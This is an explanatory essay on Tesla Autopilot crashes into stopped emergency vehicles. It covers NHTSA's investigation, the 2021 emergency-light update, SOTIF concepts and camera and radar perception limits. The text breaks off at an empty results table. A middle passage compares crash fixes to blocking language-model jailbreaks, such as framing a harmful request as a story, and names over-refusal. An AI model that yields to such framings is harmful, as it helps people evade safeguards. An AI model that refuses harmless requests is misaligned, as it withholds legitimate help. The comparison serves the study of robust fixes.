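# Scenario-specific patches versus general fixes after driver-assistance crashes

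## Driver assistance, the emergency-scene crashes and two kinds of fix

Driver-assistance systems do part of the driving while a person stays responsible for the rest. Tesla's Autopilot, one of the best known, steers the car within its lane and controls its speed. Starting in January 2018, Teslas using Autopilot or its cruise control repeatedly hit police cars, fire trucks and other vehicles stopped at emergency scenes. In August 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that investigates vehicle defects and oversees recalls, opened an investigation. A month later Tesla released the emergency-light update, software that slows the car when it detects flashing emergency lights at night. The update may have fixed whatever made the cars hit stopped vehicles, or it may have handled one kind of scene and left the underlying weakness in place. Developers of AI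 language models face the same uncertainty each time they block a newly discovered way of getting a model to misbehave.

### What the car does and what the driver does

The engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into numbered levels, and Tesla classes Autopilot as Level 2. In a letter to Tesla of 31 August 2021, NHTSA (2021) defined a Level 2 system as a feature that can control steering and speed at the same time under some circumstances, while the driver remains fully and continuously engaged. The driver keeps primary responsibility for watching the surroundings and for recognising and responding to objects and events, including obstacles in the road.

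Autopilot combines two features. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control holds a speed that the driver sets and slows the car to keep its distance from a vehicle in front. Autosteer detects lane markings, road edges and other vehicles, and keeps the car in its lane. *Autopilot Features*, in Tesla's owner's manual, warns that the cruise control "is not a collision warning or avoidance system" and that drivers should never depend on it to slow the car adequately. This division of labour is awkward because the car slows for the vehicle ahead again and again in ordinary traffic, yet the driver has to be ready for the occasion when it doesn't. Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), also handles city streets, but in customers' cars it too requires a supervising driver.

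Two further features act when a crash is close. Forward collision warning sounds a chime and highlights the vehicle ahead on the display, but does not apply the brakes. Automatic emergency braking applies them once the system calculates that a collision is unavoidable. Tesla's *Collision Avoidance Assist*, another page of the manual, states that this feature is designed to make the impact less severe, not to avoid a collision. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) reviewed sixteen of the emergency-scene crashes and found that the warning had sounded in most cases just before impact and that emergency braking had intervened in about half. Autopilot gave up control, on average, less than a second before impact. Intervention this late can make a highway-speed crash less severe, but it leaves a driver who has not been watching almost no time to prevent one.

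### The crashes and the investigation

The earliest crash on NHTSA's list happened in Culver City, California, on 22 January 2018, when a Tesla Model S hit the back of a fire truck parked along a freeway. Babst Calland's *NHTSA Opens Investigation into Tesla Crashes Involving Autopilot*, a law firm's briefing, reports that the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate federal body that investigates accidents, found that the driver had relied too much on Autopilot. The list includes one more crash in 2018, two in December 2019, three in 2020 and four in the first seven months of 2021. NHTSA published no mileage with the list, so these counts don't show whether the number of crashes per mile rose.

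On 13 August 2021 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation covering an estimated 765,000 cars. Its opening document, *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2021), lists eleven crashes, with seventeen injuries and one death. Most happened after dark, at scenes that responders had marked with vehicle lights, flares, road cones or an illuminated arrow board. NHTSA had confirmed that Autopilot or Traffic-Aware Cruise Control was on during the approach in all eleven crashes.

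Although the investigation's title named the scene of the crashes, NHTSA set out from the first day to examine more broadly how the cars detect and respond to objects, the conditions in which Autopilot works, and how Tesla monitors drivers and keeps them engaged.

By June 2022, when NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, it had added six crashes to the list and removed one. Some of the additions involved crash attenuator trucks, which carry a crushable barrier to shield road crews, so "first-responder crash" here means a crash into any stopped emergency or road-maintenance vehicle at a scene on or beside the road. All sixteen crashes on the revised list happened on controlled-access highways, the kind of road that suits Autopilot best. In the crash that NHTSA removed, in Laguna Beach in May 2018, a Tesla hit a vehicle parked out of traffic with its lights off, so the crash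 lacked the circumstance that had made the others look like a series. NHTSA kept it in its broader crash analysis.

### Recalls and over-the-air updates

A recall is a legal step that doesn't necessarily require returning the car to a workshop. According to NHTSA's *Vehicle Recalls*, a recall follows when the manufacturer or the agency determines that a vehicle creates an unreasonable safety risk or fails minimum safety standards. The manufacturer must then repair the vehicle, replace it, offer a refund or, in rare cases, buy it back. If the problem is in the software, the repair can be an over-the-air update, which the car downloads through its own data connection. Tesla carried out such a recall in October 2021. According to the recall notice in Justia's *TESLA MODEL Y 2021*, a communication error in one software version could cause false collision warnings or sudden emergency braking,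 and the remedy was a free download.

Over-the-air updates also let manufacturers change the safety behaviour of a whole fleet without declaring a defect. NHTSA (2021) objected to this after the emergency-light update, telling Tesla in a letter of 12 October 2021 that any manufacturer whose update mitigates a defect posing an unreasonable safety risk must also file a recall notice, within five working days of when it knew or should have known of the defect. The agency monitors whether a recall covers every affected vehicle and whether the manufacturer makes a proper effort to reach owners, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. asks Tesla why it failed to file recall notices* reported. A recall notice also records what the manufacturer considers the defect to be, so outsiders can compare the remedy with it.

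A defect is harder to identify in driving automation than in a cracked part. The engineer Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen (2024) write in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that NHTSA treats a behaviour, design flaw or other issue as a safety defect when the agency can associate it with a pattern of losses. They point out that the recall that eventually followed the emergency-scene investigation responded to such a pattern rather than to a single fault that an engineer could reproduce on demand. An investigator starts from crashes that resemble one another, which may share a cause or only a setting.

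### Triggering conditions and functional insufficiencies

The international standard ISO 21448 gives engineers terms for distinguishing the setting of a crash from its cause. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) sets out the standard for systems from Level 1 to Level 5. It covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, whereas an older standard, ISO 26262, covers hazards that arise when electronics or software malfunction. A draft of ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), gives the examples of a system that cannot perceive its environment correctly and one that handles variations in sensor input poorly.

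A triggering condition, in the standard's wording, is a "specific condition of a scenario that serves as an initiator" for a system reaction that contributes to hazardous behaviour. A functional insufficiency is the shortcoming that the condition activates. It may be a gap in the specification of what the car should do, or a limit on what the equipment can do. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives the example of a car that follows traffic using a radar whose field of view is too narrow for bends. The system works as intended on roads where it doesn't need a wider view, but if there is a slower car ahead on a curve, it brakes too late and the cars collide. The narrow field of view is the functional insufficiency, and the slower car on the curve is the triggering condition.

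Triggers often come in combinations. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) notes that when a detector misses an object, the triggering condition includes both the object and whatever helped to hide it, such as bad weather or an unusual appearance. A fire truck parked across a lane at night behind flares and flashing lights is one such combination, and a list of crashes alone cannot show which factor mattered.

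ISO's definition of a performance insufficiency also includes the inability to prevent, or to detect and mitigate, reasonably foreseeable misuse by the driver. The 2021 draft gives inattention while using a Level 2 system as an example. Deliberate abuse, such as attaching a fake hand to the wheel to fool a sensor, falls outside the standard. A first-responder crash can therefore involve two insufficiencies if the car fails to respond to the stopped vehicle and the system fails to keep the driver attentive enough to compensate.

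*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) points out that the definitions are circular, because hazardous behaviour is defined in terms of insufficiencies and triggers, which are themselves defined in terms of hazardous behaviour. In practice, an analyst infers the insufficiency from the failures and can describe it narrowly ("does not respond to emergency vehicles at night") or broadly ("does not respond to stationary objects"). Much of the disagreement over whether a fix was adequate comes from that choice.

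### Patches, general fixes and the cases between them

A scenario-specific patch is a change that acts only when the system recognises a particular triggering condition. A general fix changes the underlying weakness (the functional insufficiency), so it should also prevent failures under conditions nobody has seen yet. For the car with the narrow radar, a patch would be a rule that lowers its speed on the curve where it crashed, and a general fix would be a radar with a wider view.

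The case for general fixes starts with the number of possible triggers. Expósito Jiménez, Winkler and colleagues (2023), in *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite*, describe software for testing cars in conditions such as heavy snow, night-time, and both together. They consider real-world triggering conditions infinite in number and impossible to cover by hand, so they are looking for a way to work from a system's insufficiencies to the triggers. A manufacturer that adds one rule per crash has no such way to find triggers it has not yet encountered.

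Most real changes fall somewhere between the two definitions. Suppose a Tesla has hit a fire truck at night, and consider three possible responses.

Tesla could make the car slow down when its cameras detect flashing lights. This would not have helped in Laguna Beach, where the parked vehicle had its lights off.

Tesla could instead make the car brake for any stopped vehicle in its path, lit or unlit, by day or night. That rule covers both the fire truck and a broken-down car, so it looks like a general fix compared with the flashing-light rule. But it still depends on the car recognising a vehicle and judging that it has stopped. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes a fatal crash in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, in which a Model Y travelling at highway speed struck the side of a tractor-trailer turning across its path. It isn't clear that a rule about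 stopped vehicles would have applied there, because the truck was moving.

Tesla could instead strengthen driver monitoring, meaning the sensors, warnings and lockouts intended to keep the driver supervising. A driver who is watching the road can respond to an obstacle even if the car doesn't recognise it. NHTSA judged that an attentive driver would have seen the Warrenton trailer in time to avoid it. But better monitoring doesn't improve the car's perception, and when a hazard appears at the last moment, even a watchful driver may only be able to make the crash less severe. Monitoring also has its own triggering conditions, since a sensor that checks for hands on the wheel can fail to detect that the driver is distracted.

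Each of these changes is broader than the one before it, and none is general without qualification. Nor is the broader change always the better one. A flashing-light rule that works reliably may prevent more crashes than a stopped-vehicle rule that works half the time, and a car that brakes for more things has more chances to brake for nothing. Tesla's October 2021 recall notice gives the danger of that: a car that stops suddenly can cause a crash. The breadth of a fix has to be measured, and three questions do most of the work:

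1. Does it stop the original failure?
2. Does it stop close variants?
3. Does it stop different failures with the same cause?

Investigators can check a fix against the original failure by replaying the crash. NHTSA asked Tesla to do roughly this in October 2021, when it requested an assessment of whether the emergency-light update would have changed the timing or outcome of each crash on its list. Checking close variants requires new tests that change one condition, such as turning the emergency lights off, testing in daylight, or replacing the fire truck with a tow truck. Different failures with the same cause are the hardest to check, because someone must first commit to a view of the cause. NHTSA did so in 2024, when it placed the first-responder crashes in a larger category of crashes in which the front of a Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path. If that grouping is right,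 a fix for emergency scenes should be judged partly by its effect on crashes with crossing trucks and pedestrians.

The same three questions apply to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Developers train these models to refuse certain harmful requests, and a jailbreak is an input that gets a model to help anyway, for instance by presenting the request as part of a story. The wording of the input corresponds to the triggering condition, and the underlying weakness is whatever in the model lets that wording undo the refusal. Blocking one wording may or may not stop a paraphrase of it, or an unrelated trick that exploits the same weakness. Blocking too broadly makes the model refuse harmless requests, a problem that researchers call over-refusal and that resembles needless braking in a car. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate abuse, so its terms apply to jailbreaks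 only by analogy. People who write jailbreaks try one variant after another until something works, whereas a car comes upon a parked fire truck by chance.

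## The 2021 emergency-light update and the crashes that followed

Tesla released the emergency-light update in late September 2021 in software version 2021.24.12. A Twitter user noticed a new passage about it in his car's owner's manual, and Electrek's *Tesla says Autopilot can now detect and slow down for emergency vehicles* reprinted the passage. Tesla later copied it almost unchanged into the manuals for other models, and it remains the main public account of how the software behaves.

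### What the update does

According to the manual, the car responds only when all of these conditions hold:

- Autosteer is on. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control alone isn't enough, although NHTSA's investigation covered crashes with either feature running.
- It is night.
- The car is on a "high speed road". Tesla gives no figure for the speed.
- The car detects lights from an emergency vehicle.
- The car has the feature. At release, the passage named only the Model 3 and the Model Y.

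The car then slows down, shows a message about it on the touchscreen, sounds a chime, and reminds the driver to keep both hands on the wheel. Once the lights have passed, or the car no longer detects them, Autopilot returns to the cruising speed. A driver who thinks the slowdown is unnecessary can end it sooner by tapping the accelerator.

The passage describes only a slowdown, and Tesla doesn't give its size. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) estimates from the available crash videos that drivers could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds before impact. At 70 miles per hour, a car covers about 250 metres in that time. If the update slowed the car to 50, the same distance would take about eleven seconds, giving the driver at most three more. If nobody braked, the car would still hit the fire truck, with about half the energy. The chime may matter more than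 the lower speed, because it could alert a distracted driver who still has time to look up. To that extent, the update addresses the driver's supervision as well as the car's perception, but only where flashing lights trigger it.

The condition for speeding up again depends on the lights, not on whether the road ahead is clear. If a lorry hides the lights, or the cameras lose them for another reason, then under the manual's wording the car could resume its cruising speed with the fire truck still in the lane. Nothing in the passage indicates that the software guards against this.

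When the passage appeared, the car news site Jalopnik also asked whether the restriction to night meant that the cameras can't pick out flashing lights against a bright sky, or that Tesla wanted to avoid false alarms from sunlight on coloured surfaces. It noted that the passage doesn't require the emergency vehicle to be stationary, so a Tesla might slow down for an ambulance that is overtaking it.

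Early accounts from owners suggest that the software responded to emergency lights without much regard to where the emergency vehicle was. Holderith (2021), in *Tesla Autopilot Will Now Recognize Emergency Lights, Reduce Speed*, described a video in which a Tesla detected the lights of a parked police car but didn't show the police car on its display. Another owner reported that his car had reacted to an emergency vehicle travelling the other way on the far side of a divided highway. These are two anecdotes from a Reddit discussion, and the display may not show everything the software detects. Still, they are consistent with a rule that slows the car when it detects flashing lights, whether or not anything is blocking the lane.

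### What the update leaves out

According to the manual, the update works only at night, so it would have done nothing in the first crash on NHTSA's list, in Culver City. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), in *Car with automated vehicle controls crashes into fire truck*, puts that crash at about 8:40 on a Monday morning. The fire truck stood diagonally across the carpool lane in which the Tesla was travelling.

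The update would also do nothing for a stopped vehicle without emergency lights, such as a broken-down car or the unlit vehicle in Laguna Beach. It isn't clear whether the warning lights on a road-maintenance truck would count as emergency lights. NHTSA's list includes crashes into crash attenuator trucks, but the manual mentions only emergency vehicles.

Coverage of Tesla's own cars was incomplete too. By 2022 Tesla had added the passage to the manual for the Model S built from 2021 onward, and it also appears in a manual for the Model X, both with the proviso "if available in your market region". Tesla's *Autosteer*, a page of the manual for the 2012 to 2020 Model S, omits the passage, warns that the car may not detect emergency lights and describes no slowdown. The manual displayed in a particular car is better evidence of that car's features than a manual found online. Not Tesla App's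 *Tesla is rolling out the ability to detect emergency vehicles* explains that Tesla can limit a passage in the in-car manual to vehicles that have the feature. An online manual may not match a particular car, since features also vary by region, equipment and software version.

Even for cars with the update, Tesla tells owners never to "depend on Autopilot features to determine the presence of emergency vehicles." It adds that the car may not detect the lights in all situations and that drivers should watch the road and be ready to act.

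Tesla also warns of a wider problem than emergency lights. *Self-Driving Limitations and Warnings*, in the 2026 manual, still cautions that the cruise control may not brake when a vehicle ahead moves aside and reveals a stationary one, especially above 50 miles per hour. It also warns that Autosteer may not stop for an object that completely blocks the lane. These warnings don't show how often the cars fail, because a manufacturer has legal reasons to keep them after a problem has become rare, but Tesla has not told its customers that they can stop worrying about stationary vehicles.

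Fred Lambert, the editor of Electrek, had made a similar point in September 2021. He thought NHTSA's investigation was misguided because Autopilot had trouble stopping for any motionless object on a highway, and vehicles stopped on highways are often emergency vehicles. His argument is an odd reason to dismiss the investigation, since it implies that the suspected weakness was broader, but it does give good reason to doubt that detecting emergency lights would fix the problem.

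### NHTSA's questions and Tesla's unpublished answer

On 12 October 2021, within about three weeks of the release, NHTSA (2021) sent Tesla a list of questions about the update. It asked whether Tesla intended to file a recall for the updated cars and, if not, what its technical or legal basis was for declining. In Transport Topics' *US Regulators Seek Answers From Tesla Over Lack of Recall*, Philip Koopman read the letter as a clear sign that the agency wanted a recall.

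NHTSA also asked for a chronology of the events and studies behind the update, including any field incidents that had prompted it. Commentators had already disagreed about Tesla's reasons. Holderith thought the update was probably a response to the investigation, whereas Lambert thought Tesla was adding behaviour that it would need for Full Self-Driving anyway. The reason mattered legally because, if Tesla had written the software in response to its cars hitting fire trucks, it would have been harder to argue that the update was an ordinary improvement rather than the repair of a safety defect.

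NHTSA also asked which models had received the update, how Tesla had chosen them, and why any others could not accept it. It requested the date of every release, including those in "shadow mode", in which software runs in the background without controlling the car. Shadow-mode records could show how often the software recognised an emergency scene, or mistook something else for one, before it could slow the car.

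NHTSA's most useful request for judging the fix was that Tesla assess each of the twelve crashes mentioned in the agency's 31 August letter as if the update had been running. Tesla was also to include any supporting analysis.

To answer properly, Tesla would have had to reconstruct each car's approach, including whether Autosteer was on, at what distance the software would have detected the lights, and how much speed the car would have lost before impact. Recorded video and vehicle logs could establish much of that, but not how the driver would have responded to the chime, which would have determined the outcome in many of these crashes. A careful answer would therefore have given a range of outcomes for each crash, from the impact speed if the driver never reacted to the chance of a complete stop if the driver braked at once.

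NHTSA gave Tesla until 1 November 2021 to respond and reminded the company that failing to do so fully could bring civil penalties of up to $22,992 per violation per day, capped at about $115 million for a related series of violations.

Tesla's answer has not been made public. Tesla had already asked for confidential treatment of its entire partial response to the August letter, Carrier Management (2021) reported. Two notices in the investigation's file, NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request* (2021) and NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request* (2022), dated 12 October 2021 and 14 February 2022, each record that Tesla requested confidentiality for an entire response and that no public version exists. Neither notice identifies the letter Tesla was answering. After NHTSA upgraded the investigation, Tesla sent nine responses between September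 and December 2022, all of them confidential in full, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Responses to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2022).

When NHTSA upgraded the investigation in June 2022, it said it had asked about the update but gave no finding on its effect. NHTSA's closing summary, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), doesn't discuss the update. The recall Tesla filed in December 2023 addressed driver misuse and warnings.

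### Crashes after the release

Teslas continued to hit vehicles at emergency scenes after the update. A crash is evidence against the update's detection of lights only if the car had the update, Autosteer was on, and the crash happened at night on a high-speed road with emergency lights showing. No crash described below clearly meets all of these conditions.

NHTSA lists a collision in Petaluma, California, in September 2021 but gives only the month, so the crash may have happened shortly before or after Tesla released the update.

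The crash in Desert Center, California, in January 2022 came about four months after the release. NHTSA groups it with the Petaluma crash and an August crash in Orlando as involving first-responder vehicles or crash attenuator trucks in the roadway. The agency also lists it among the crashes with Autopilot engaged, all on controlled-access highways, so the road probably met the update's speed condition. NHTSA's summary doesn't give the hour, the lighting, the Tesla model or its software version. Crashes of this kind therefore continued after the release, but it is unclear whether in this one the update failed to detect the lights, responded too weakly or wasn't installed on the car.

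The crash near Walnut Creek, California, is better documented. *Feds investigating fatal crash where Tesla plowed into parked firetruck* (McMichael, 2023) reports that a 2014 Model S hit a parked fire truck on Interstate 680 shortly before 4 a.m. on 18 February 2023. The driver died, a passenger suffered major injuries, and four firefighters went to hospital for evaluation. According to Fox 5 DC's *Feds suspect Tesla that hit fire truck in deadly I-680 crash*, the crew had parked the truck diagonally, with its lights on, to protect people working at an earlier accident.

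Tesla later confirmed that driver assistance was involved. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla confirms in NHTSA filing fatal Model S crash in February involved Autopilot* says the confirmation came in a report under NHTSA's Standing General Order, a 2021 order that requires manufacturers to disclose certain crashes involving systems at Level 2 automation or higher. ABC7 Bay Area's *Tesla that hit fire truck in deadly I-680 crash in Walnut Creek* (2023) also reported that Tesla had disclosed the use of its driver-assist system.

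The scene was therefore close to the one Tesla had designed the update for: a fire truck with its lights on, on a freeway, in the dark. But the car was nine years old, and the manual for the Model S of those years describes no slowdown. The car very probably lacked the update, though no published finding confirms this. If so, the crash shows that seventeen months after the release, some Teslas could still drive on Autopilot without the protection Tesla had given newer cars, but it is not evidence of how well the software detects lights.

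In June 2024, a Tesla hit a parked police vehicle in Fullerton, California. The police vehicle's emergency lights were flashing, and the officer had put out flares. The driver told police he had engaged the car's "self-drive" system and was using his phone, according to ABC News' *Tesla driver tells police he was using 'self-drive' system*. NHTSA said it had contacted Tesla for more information.

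"Self-drive" is the driver's phrase and could refer to Autopilot or to Full Self-Driving. The manual ties the slowdown to Autosteer, and Full Self-Driving may handle such a scene with different software. A driver may also be mistaken about what was running, or have a motive to blame the car. Without Tesla's logs, nobody can tell whether this car had the update or whether the conditions for the slowdown were met. The crash does show that, even with both flashing lights and flares at the scene, neither the car nor the man supervising it prevented the collision.

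### Why the record gives no success rate

Calculating the update's success rate would require a count of the occasions when it could have helped, meaning every time a Tesla with the update approached a lit emergency scene at night with Autosteer on. Tesla has published neither this count nor the mileage needed to estimate it. There is also no count of crashes avoided, because nobody has to report it when the chime sounds and the driver brakes. Even a full log of slowdowns would overstate the benefit, because many of those drivers would have seen the lights without help.

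Crash counts alone are a poor measure of the update's effect because the fleet changed. NHTSA put the number of cars under investigation at 765,000 in August 2021, 830,000 in June 2022 and 2,031,220 when it closed the case in April 2024. Part of the increase reflects a wider range of model years, but much of it is growth in the fleet. Four crashes a year would be about 5.2 per million cars in a fleet of 765,000, but about 2.0 per million in a fleet of 2,031,220. A flat count could therefore hide a large improvement, or just a change in how much people used Autopilot.

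Crash reporting also changed when the Standing General Order took effect in the summer of 2021, just before the update. NHTSA was therefore more likely to hear of a crash that happened after the release than one before it. Reports could also arrive very late, so a recent period can appear to have fewer crashes than it did. NHTSA learned of one 2020 crash through the order only in March 2022 (the agency's summary places it in El Paso, its list in Houston). In October 2025, NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla because the company had submitted numerous reports several months or more after the crashes (*Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025).

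Even if all these problems went away and the fleet, the driving and the reporting stayed constant, there would be too few crashes to judge the update quickly. NHTSA's revised list has 15 crashes in the 45 months from January 2018 to September 2021, or one every three months on average. If crashes occur independently at a steady rate, the chance of having none in a given period is e raised to minus the number expected. With no improvement, three crashes would be expected in nine months, so the chance of none would be e⁻³, or about 5%. If the update had halved the rate, the chance would be e⁻¹·⁵, or about 22%. Nine months without a crash would therefore be some evidence of improvement, but it could happen with a useless update and would be quite unlikely even with one that halved the rate.

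NHTSA's revised list includes only one crash, at Desert Center, in the eight months from October 2021 through May 2022, just before the list was published. The old rate would predict 2.7 crashes in that time, with about a 25% chance of one or none, so the low count is no reason to think anything had changed.

The result changes if the baseline is only the last 22 months of the period, starting in December 2019, when fourteen of the fifteen crashes happened. At that faster rate, one would expect about five crashes in eight months, and the chance of one or none falls to about 4%. A defender of the update could fairly cite this figure, since the recent rate probably reflects the size of the 2021 fleet better than the 2018 rate does.

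But a count that starts in December 2019 begins with the cluster. The revised list shows no crashes in the 22 months before that, when the emergency-light update didn't exist either. NHTSA opened its investigation because crashes had accumulated, and Tesla released the update a month later. An unusually bad run tends to be followed by a better one even if a change made in between does nothing, because part of the bad run was chance (an effect called regression to the mean). Fifteen crashes are too few to show how much of the run was chance and how much came from a growing fleet.

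Tesla could better assess the update's effect by comparing crashes per mile driven at night on Autopilot in cars that received it and cars that did not. The comparison would have to account for the older cars' different hardware and perhaps different drivers. Tesla could also examine how soon drivers looked up or braked after each slowdown, among other things, and compare this with what happened in similar scenes before the update. Near misses are far more common than crashes, so Tesla could get an answer much sooner from these records.

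Crash counts alone would take years to show whether the update worked. At one crash every three months, three years would bring an average of twelve crashes without an improvement and six if the update halved the rate. Without an improvement, six or fewer would still occur by chance about 5% of the time. Even if the update had halved the rate, the count would be that low only about 60% of the time. The cars and their use would also have to stay much the same over those three years, but the number of Teslas under investigation more than doubled in the 32 months before NHTSA closed the case.

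## Why the perception layer failed

The way these cars detect obstacles gives some indication of what the emergency-light update fixed, which crash counts can't show. Driver-assistance systems in general have difficulty with stopped vehicles on fast roads, and flashing lights may add to it. How much the update fixed depends on which of these difficulties caused the crashes.

### How the software picks out an obstacle

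At 70 miles per hour, a car needs about 160 metres to stop if it brakes at a comfortable 3 metres per second squared, and about 70 metres if it brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared. Both distances are four times what they would be at 35 miles per hour, so on a highway the software has to identify an obstacle while it is still far away and the sensors provide little data about it.

Until 2021 Teslas combined cameras with a forward radar. A radar sends out radio waves and uses the reflections to measure an object's position, signal power and relative velocity, as *Making Radar Detections Safe for Autonomous Driving* explains. Radar can easily separate moving traffic from the road by its velocity, but a stopped car approaches at the same speed as every sign and bridge. *Perceiving with Confidence*, an engineering blog post from the chip maker NVIDIA, notes that a dense cluster of motionless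 reflections could be a railing, a broken-down car or an overpass, and that classical radar processing often cannot tell which. A car that braked for all of them would be undrivable, so engineers have commonly filtered out reflections from stationary objects or given them little weight. The carmaker Polestar warns its owners that radar is much worse at detecting a vehicle ahead when that vehicle's speed differs greatly from their own.

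The same filter can remove a lorry crossing the road. Radar measures velocity along the line between the car and the object. A lorry crossing at right angles moves neither towards the car nor away from it, so its radar return looks much like the background.

Cameras could make up for this, but they have limits too. A neural network called an object detector marks the objects in each image and gives each one a confidence score between 0 and 1. At 150 metres, an ordinary car is only about 16 pixels wide in the image from a camera with 1,280 pixels across a 50-degree view. The detector also learns from labelled pictures, so it tends to be less reliable on things rarely seen in those pictures, such as a trailer from the side or a fire truck parked diagonally.

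Engineers then have to choose the confidence threshold at which the system brakes. Suppose a car passes 200,000 signs, bridges and barriers in a year of highway driving. If the software mistakes one in 10,000 for an obstacle, the car will brake unnecessarily twenty times a year, while its owner may go years without meeting a stopped vehicle in the lane. Unnecessary braking can drive away customers and cause rear-end collisions, so engineers have good reason to set the threshold high and rely on the driver to brake when the system doesn't.

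Ford's account of this trade-off in BlueCruise is public. BlueCruise is a Level 2 system that uses radar and cameras and allows hands-free driving on certain highways. The NTSB's report on two fatal BlueCruise crashes in 2024 found that above 65 miles per hour, Ford's cruise control doesn't slow for stationary vehicles even when it has detected them. (NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025) puts the cut-off at 62.) "Stationary" here means that the sensors have never registered the vehicle as moving. Ford chose this because it was worried about sudden braking for signs, overpasses and bridge abutments. Emergency braking still operates at those speeds, but only when radar and camera together give high confidence.

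### The case that flashing lights caused the crashes

Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) tested in *PaniCar* whether emergency lights themselves interfere with detection. They used the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3 to film a Honda Civic fitted with red and blue flashers, which were off for fifteen seconds and then on for fifteen. They ran the video through four open-source object detectors. Confidence that the Honda was a car stayed above 0.9 while the lights were off but fluctuated once they were on, falling below 0.4 in three of the detectors (YOLOv9, Faster R-CNN and SSD). SSD's score dropped from 0.98 to 0.03 between one pair of frames.

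The effect appeared with all seven driver-assistance cameras the researchers tested: the Tesla's, one from a carmaker they don't name, and five from sellers of simpler devices. Software that tracks objects from frame to frame, which might have bridged the gaps, didn't help. The best evidence that the lights were responsible is that the confidence scores in one recording rose and fell about 1.3 times a second, the same frequency that a light sensor measured from the flashers.

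Darkness was necessary too. When the researchers filmed a Ford Fiesta from five metres away as daylight faded, Faster R-CNN's lowest confidence score with the flashers on was 0.95 in the brightest conditions and 0.59 in complete darkness. With the flashers off, confidence stayed high even in the dark. This fits most of the emergency-scene crashes, but not the daytime crash in Culver City.

None of this shows what Tesla's software does. The researchers used Tesla's camera but had no access to its detector, and they caution in a disclaimer that the real causes of the crashes may differ from their findings. "I do not claim that I know why Teslas crash into emergency vehicles," one of them, Ben Nassi, said in *Emergency Vehicle Lights Can Screw Up a Car’s Automated Driving System*, Ben-Gurion University of the Negev's repost of a WIRED article about an earlier version of the study. NHTSA told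 WIRED that it knew of some driver-assistance systems that had not responded appropriately when flashing lights were present, but it named no manufacturer.

It is also unclear how much harm a flickering score does. The Model 3's camera records 36 frames a second, so each 1.3-hertz cycle covers about 28 frames, and the detectors still recognised the car in many of them. Driver-assistance software might still brake if it needs only a few high-confidence frames rather than sustained high confidence.

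Nassi suspected the lights from the start, reasoning that ambulances, police cars and fire trucks have different shapes and sizes, so vehicle type couldn't explain the crashes. But the vehicles were also all standing still, and the lights are a common factor partly because NHTSA dropped the unlit Laguna Beach crash from its list.

### The case that stopped objects are the problem

Teslas on Autopilot have also hit things that have no emergency lights, as we would expect if the lights were incidental. The NTSB investigated three such fatal crashes. In Williston, Florida, in 2016 and in Delray Beach, Florida, in 2019, a Tesla drove into the side of a tractor-trailer crossing the road. In Mountain View, California, in 2018, a Tesla hit the end of a highway barrier. The car did not brake for the obstacle in any of the three crashes. The Warrenton crash of 2023, also into a crossing tractor-trailer,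 is a similar case.

These crashes rule out flashing lights as the only cause of Autopilot's failures to stop, but they don't establish one other cause for all of them. A radar filter that discards anything not moving with or against the traffic could explain why Autopilot didn't stop for a crossing trailer, a barrier and a parked fire truck. But a camera might miss each of them for a different reason, and in Mountain View Autopilot had first steered the car out of its lane.

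The two BlueCruise crashes are closer to a clean test, since both involved ordinary cars standing still on a highway. In San Antonio, Texas, a Ford Mustang Mach-E travelling at 74.7 miles per hour hit a Honda CR-V stopped in the centre lane at night. Emergency braking was switched on but never triggered. In Philadelphia a week later, another Mach-E hit two stationary cars. NTSB (2026) found no braking or steering by the driver or the system before either impact.

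The San Antonio crash doesn't isolate the effect of being stationary, however, because the Honda may also have been hard to see. According to Spotlight PA (2026), a driver who avoided it said that neither its taillights nor its hazard lights were working, but police body-camera footage taken after the crash showed some lights on. The NTSB concluded that the combination of a stationary vehicle, highway speed and darkness probably exceeded the capabilities of the Fords' collision-avoidance systems. Ford told investigators it would not expect current systems that combine radar and cameras to do better in such conditions. NHTSA also found four more frontal collisions between Fords and stopped or slow vehicles or other stationary objects, and many complaints from owners that the cruise control had failed to slow for a stopped or slow vehicle.

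The Ford crashes show that a car can fail to stop for a stationary vehicle even when no emergency scene is involved, and that this can result from a deliberate setting. But Ford and Tesla use different software, and nobody outside Tesla has shown that Autopilot had a similar speed cut-off.

Both explanations may be right. Most of the crashes on NHTSA's first list happened before Tesla began leaving radar out of its cars, and interference with a camera can't explain why the radar didn't prompt the car to brake. Feldman and his co-authors acknowledge this gap. But if the software gave little weight to stationary radar returns unless the camera confirmed them, flashing lights could have prevented that confirmation. A parked fire truck would then be hard to detect even with its lights off, and harder at night with them flashing. Driving the same Tesla towards the same parked truck on a dark test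 track, with the truck's lights on and then off, would show how much each factor contributes, but Tesla has published no such test.

### What a light detector repairs

If flashing lights degrade detection, the emergency-light update targets roughly the right conditions, because the lights that make the truck harder to detect also trigger the slowdown. The update compensates for the weakness without removing it, because the software may still fail to detect the truck. If the software has trouble with stopped and crossing objects in general, the update covers only those with emergency lights at night.

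Feldman and his co-authors built Caracetamol, a fix that works on the detection itself. A neural network removes the flare from each camera image and passes the cleaned image to a copy of the detector retrained on emergency lights. The original detector also examines the untouched image, so that nothing it would have found is lost. Caracetamol then combines the results. A standard collection of 100,000 driving images contained no flashing emergency lights at night, so the researchers added artificial ones to about 27,500 night-time pictures for the retraining.

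Feldman and colleagues tested the parts on real YouTube videos of emergency vehicles. The table gives their results for the simpler of their two methods of adding artificial lights.

| Detector | Version | Average confidence | Detections above 0.5 | Detections above 0.8 |
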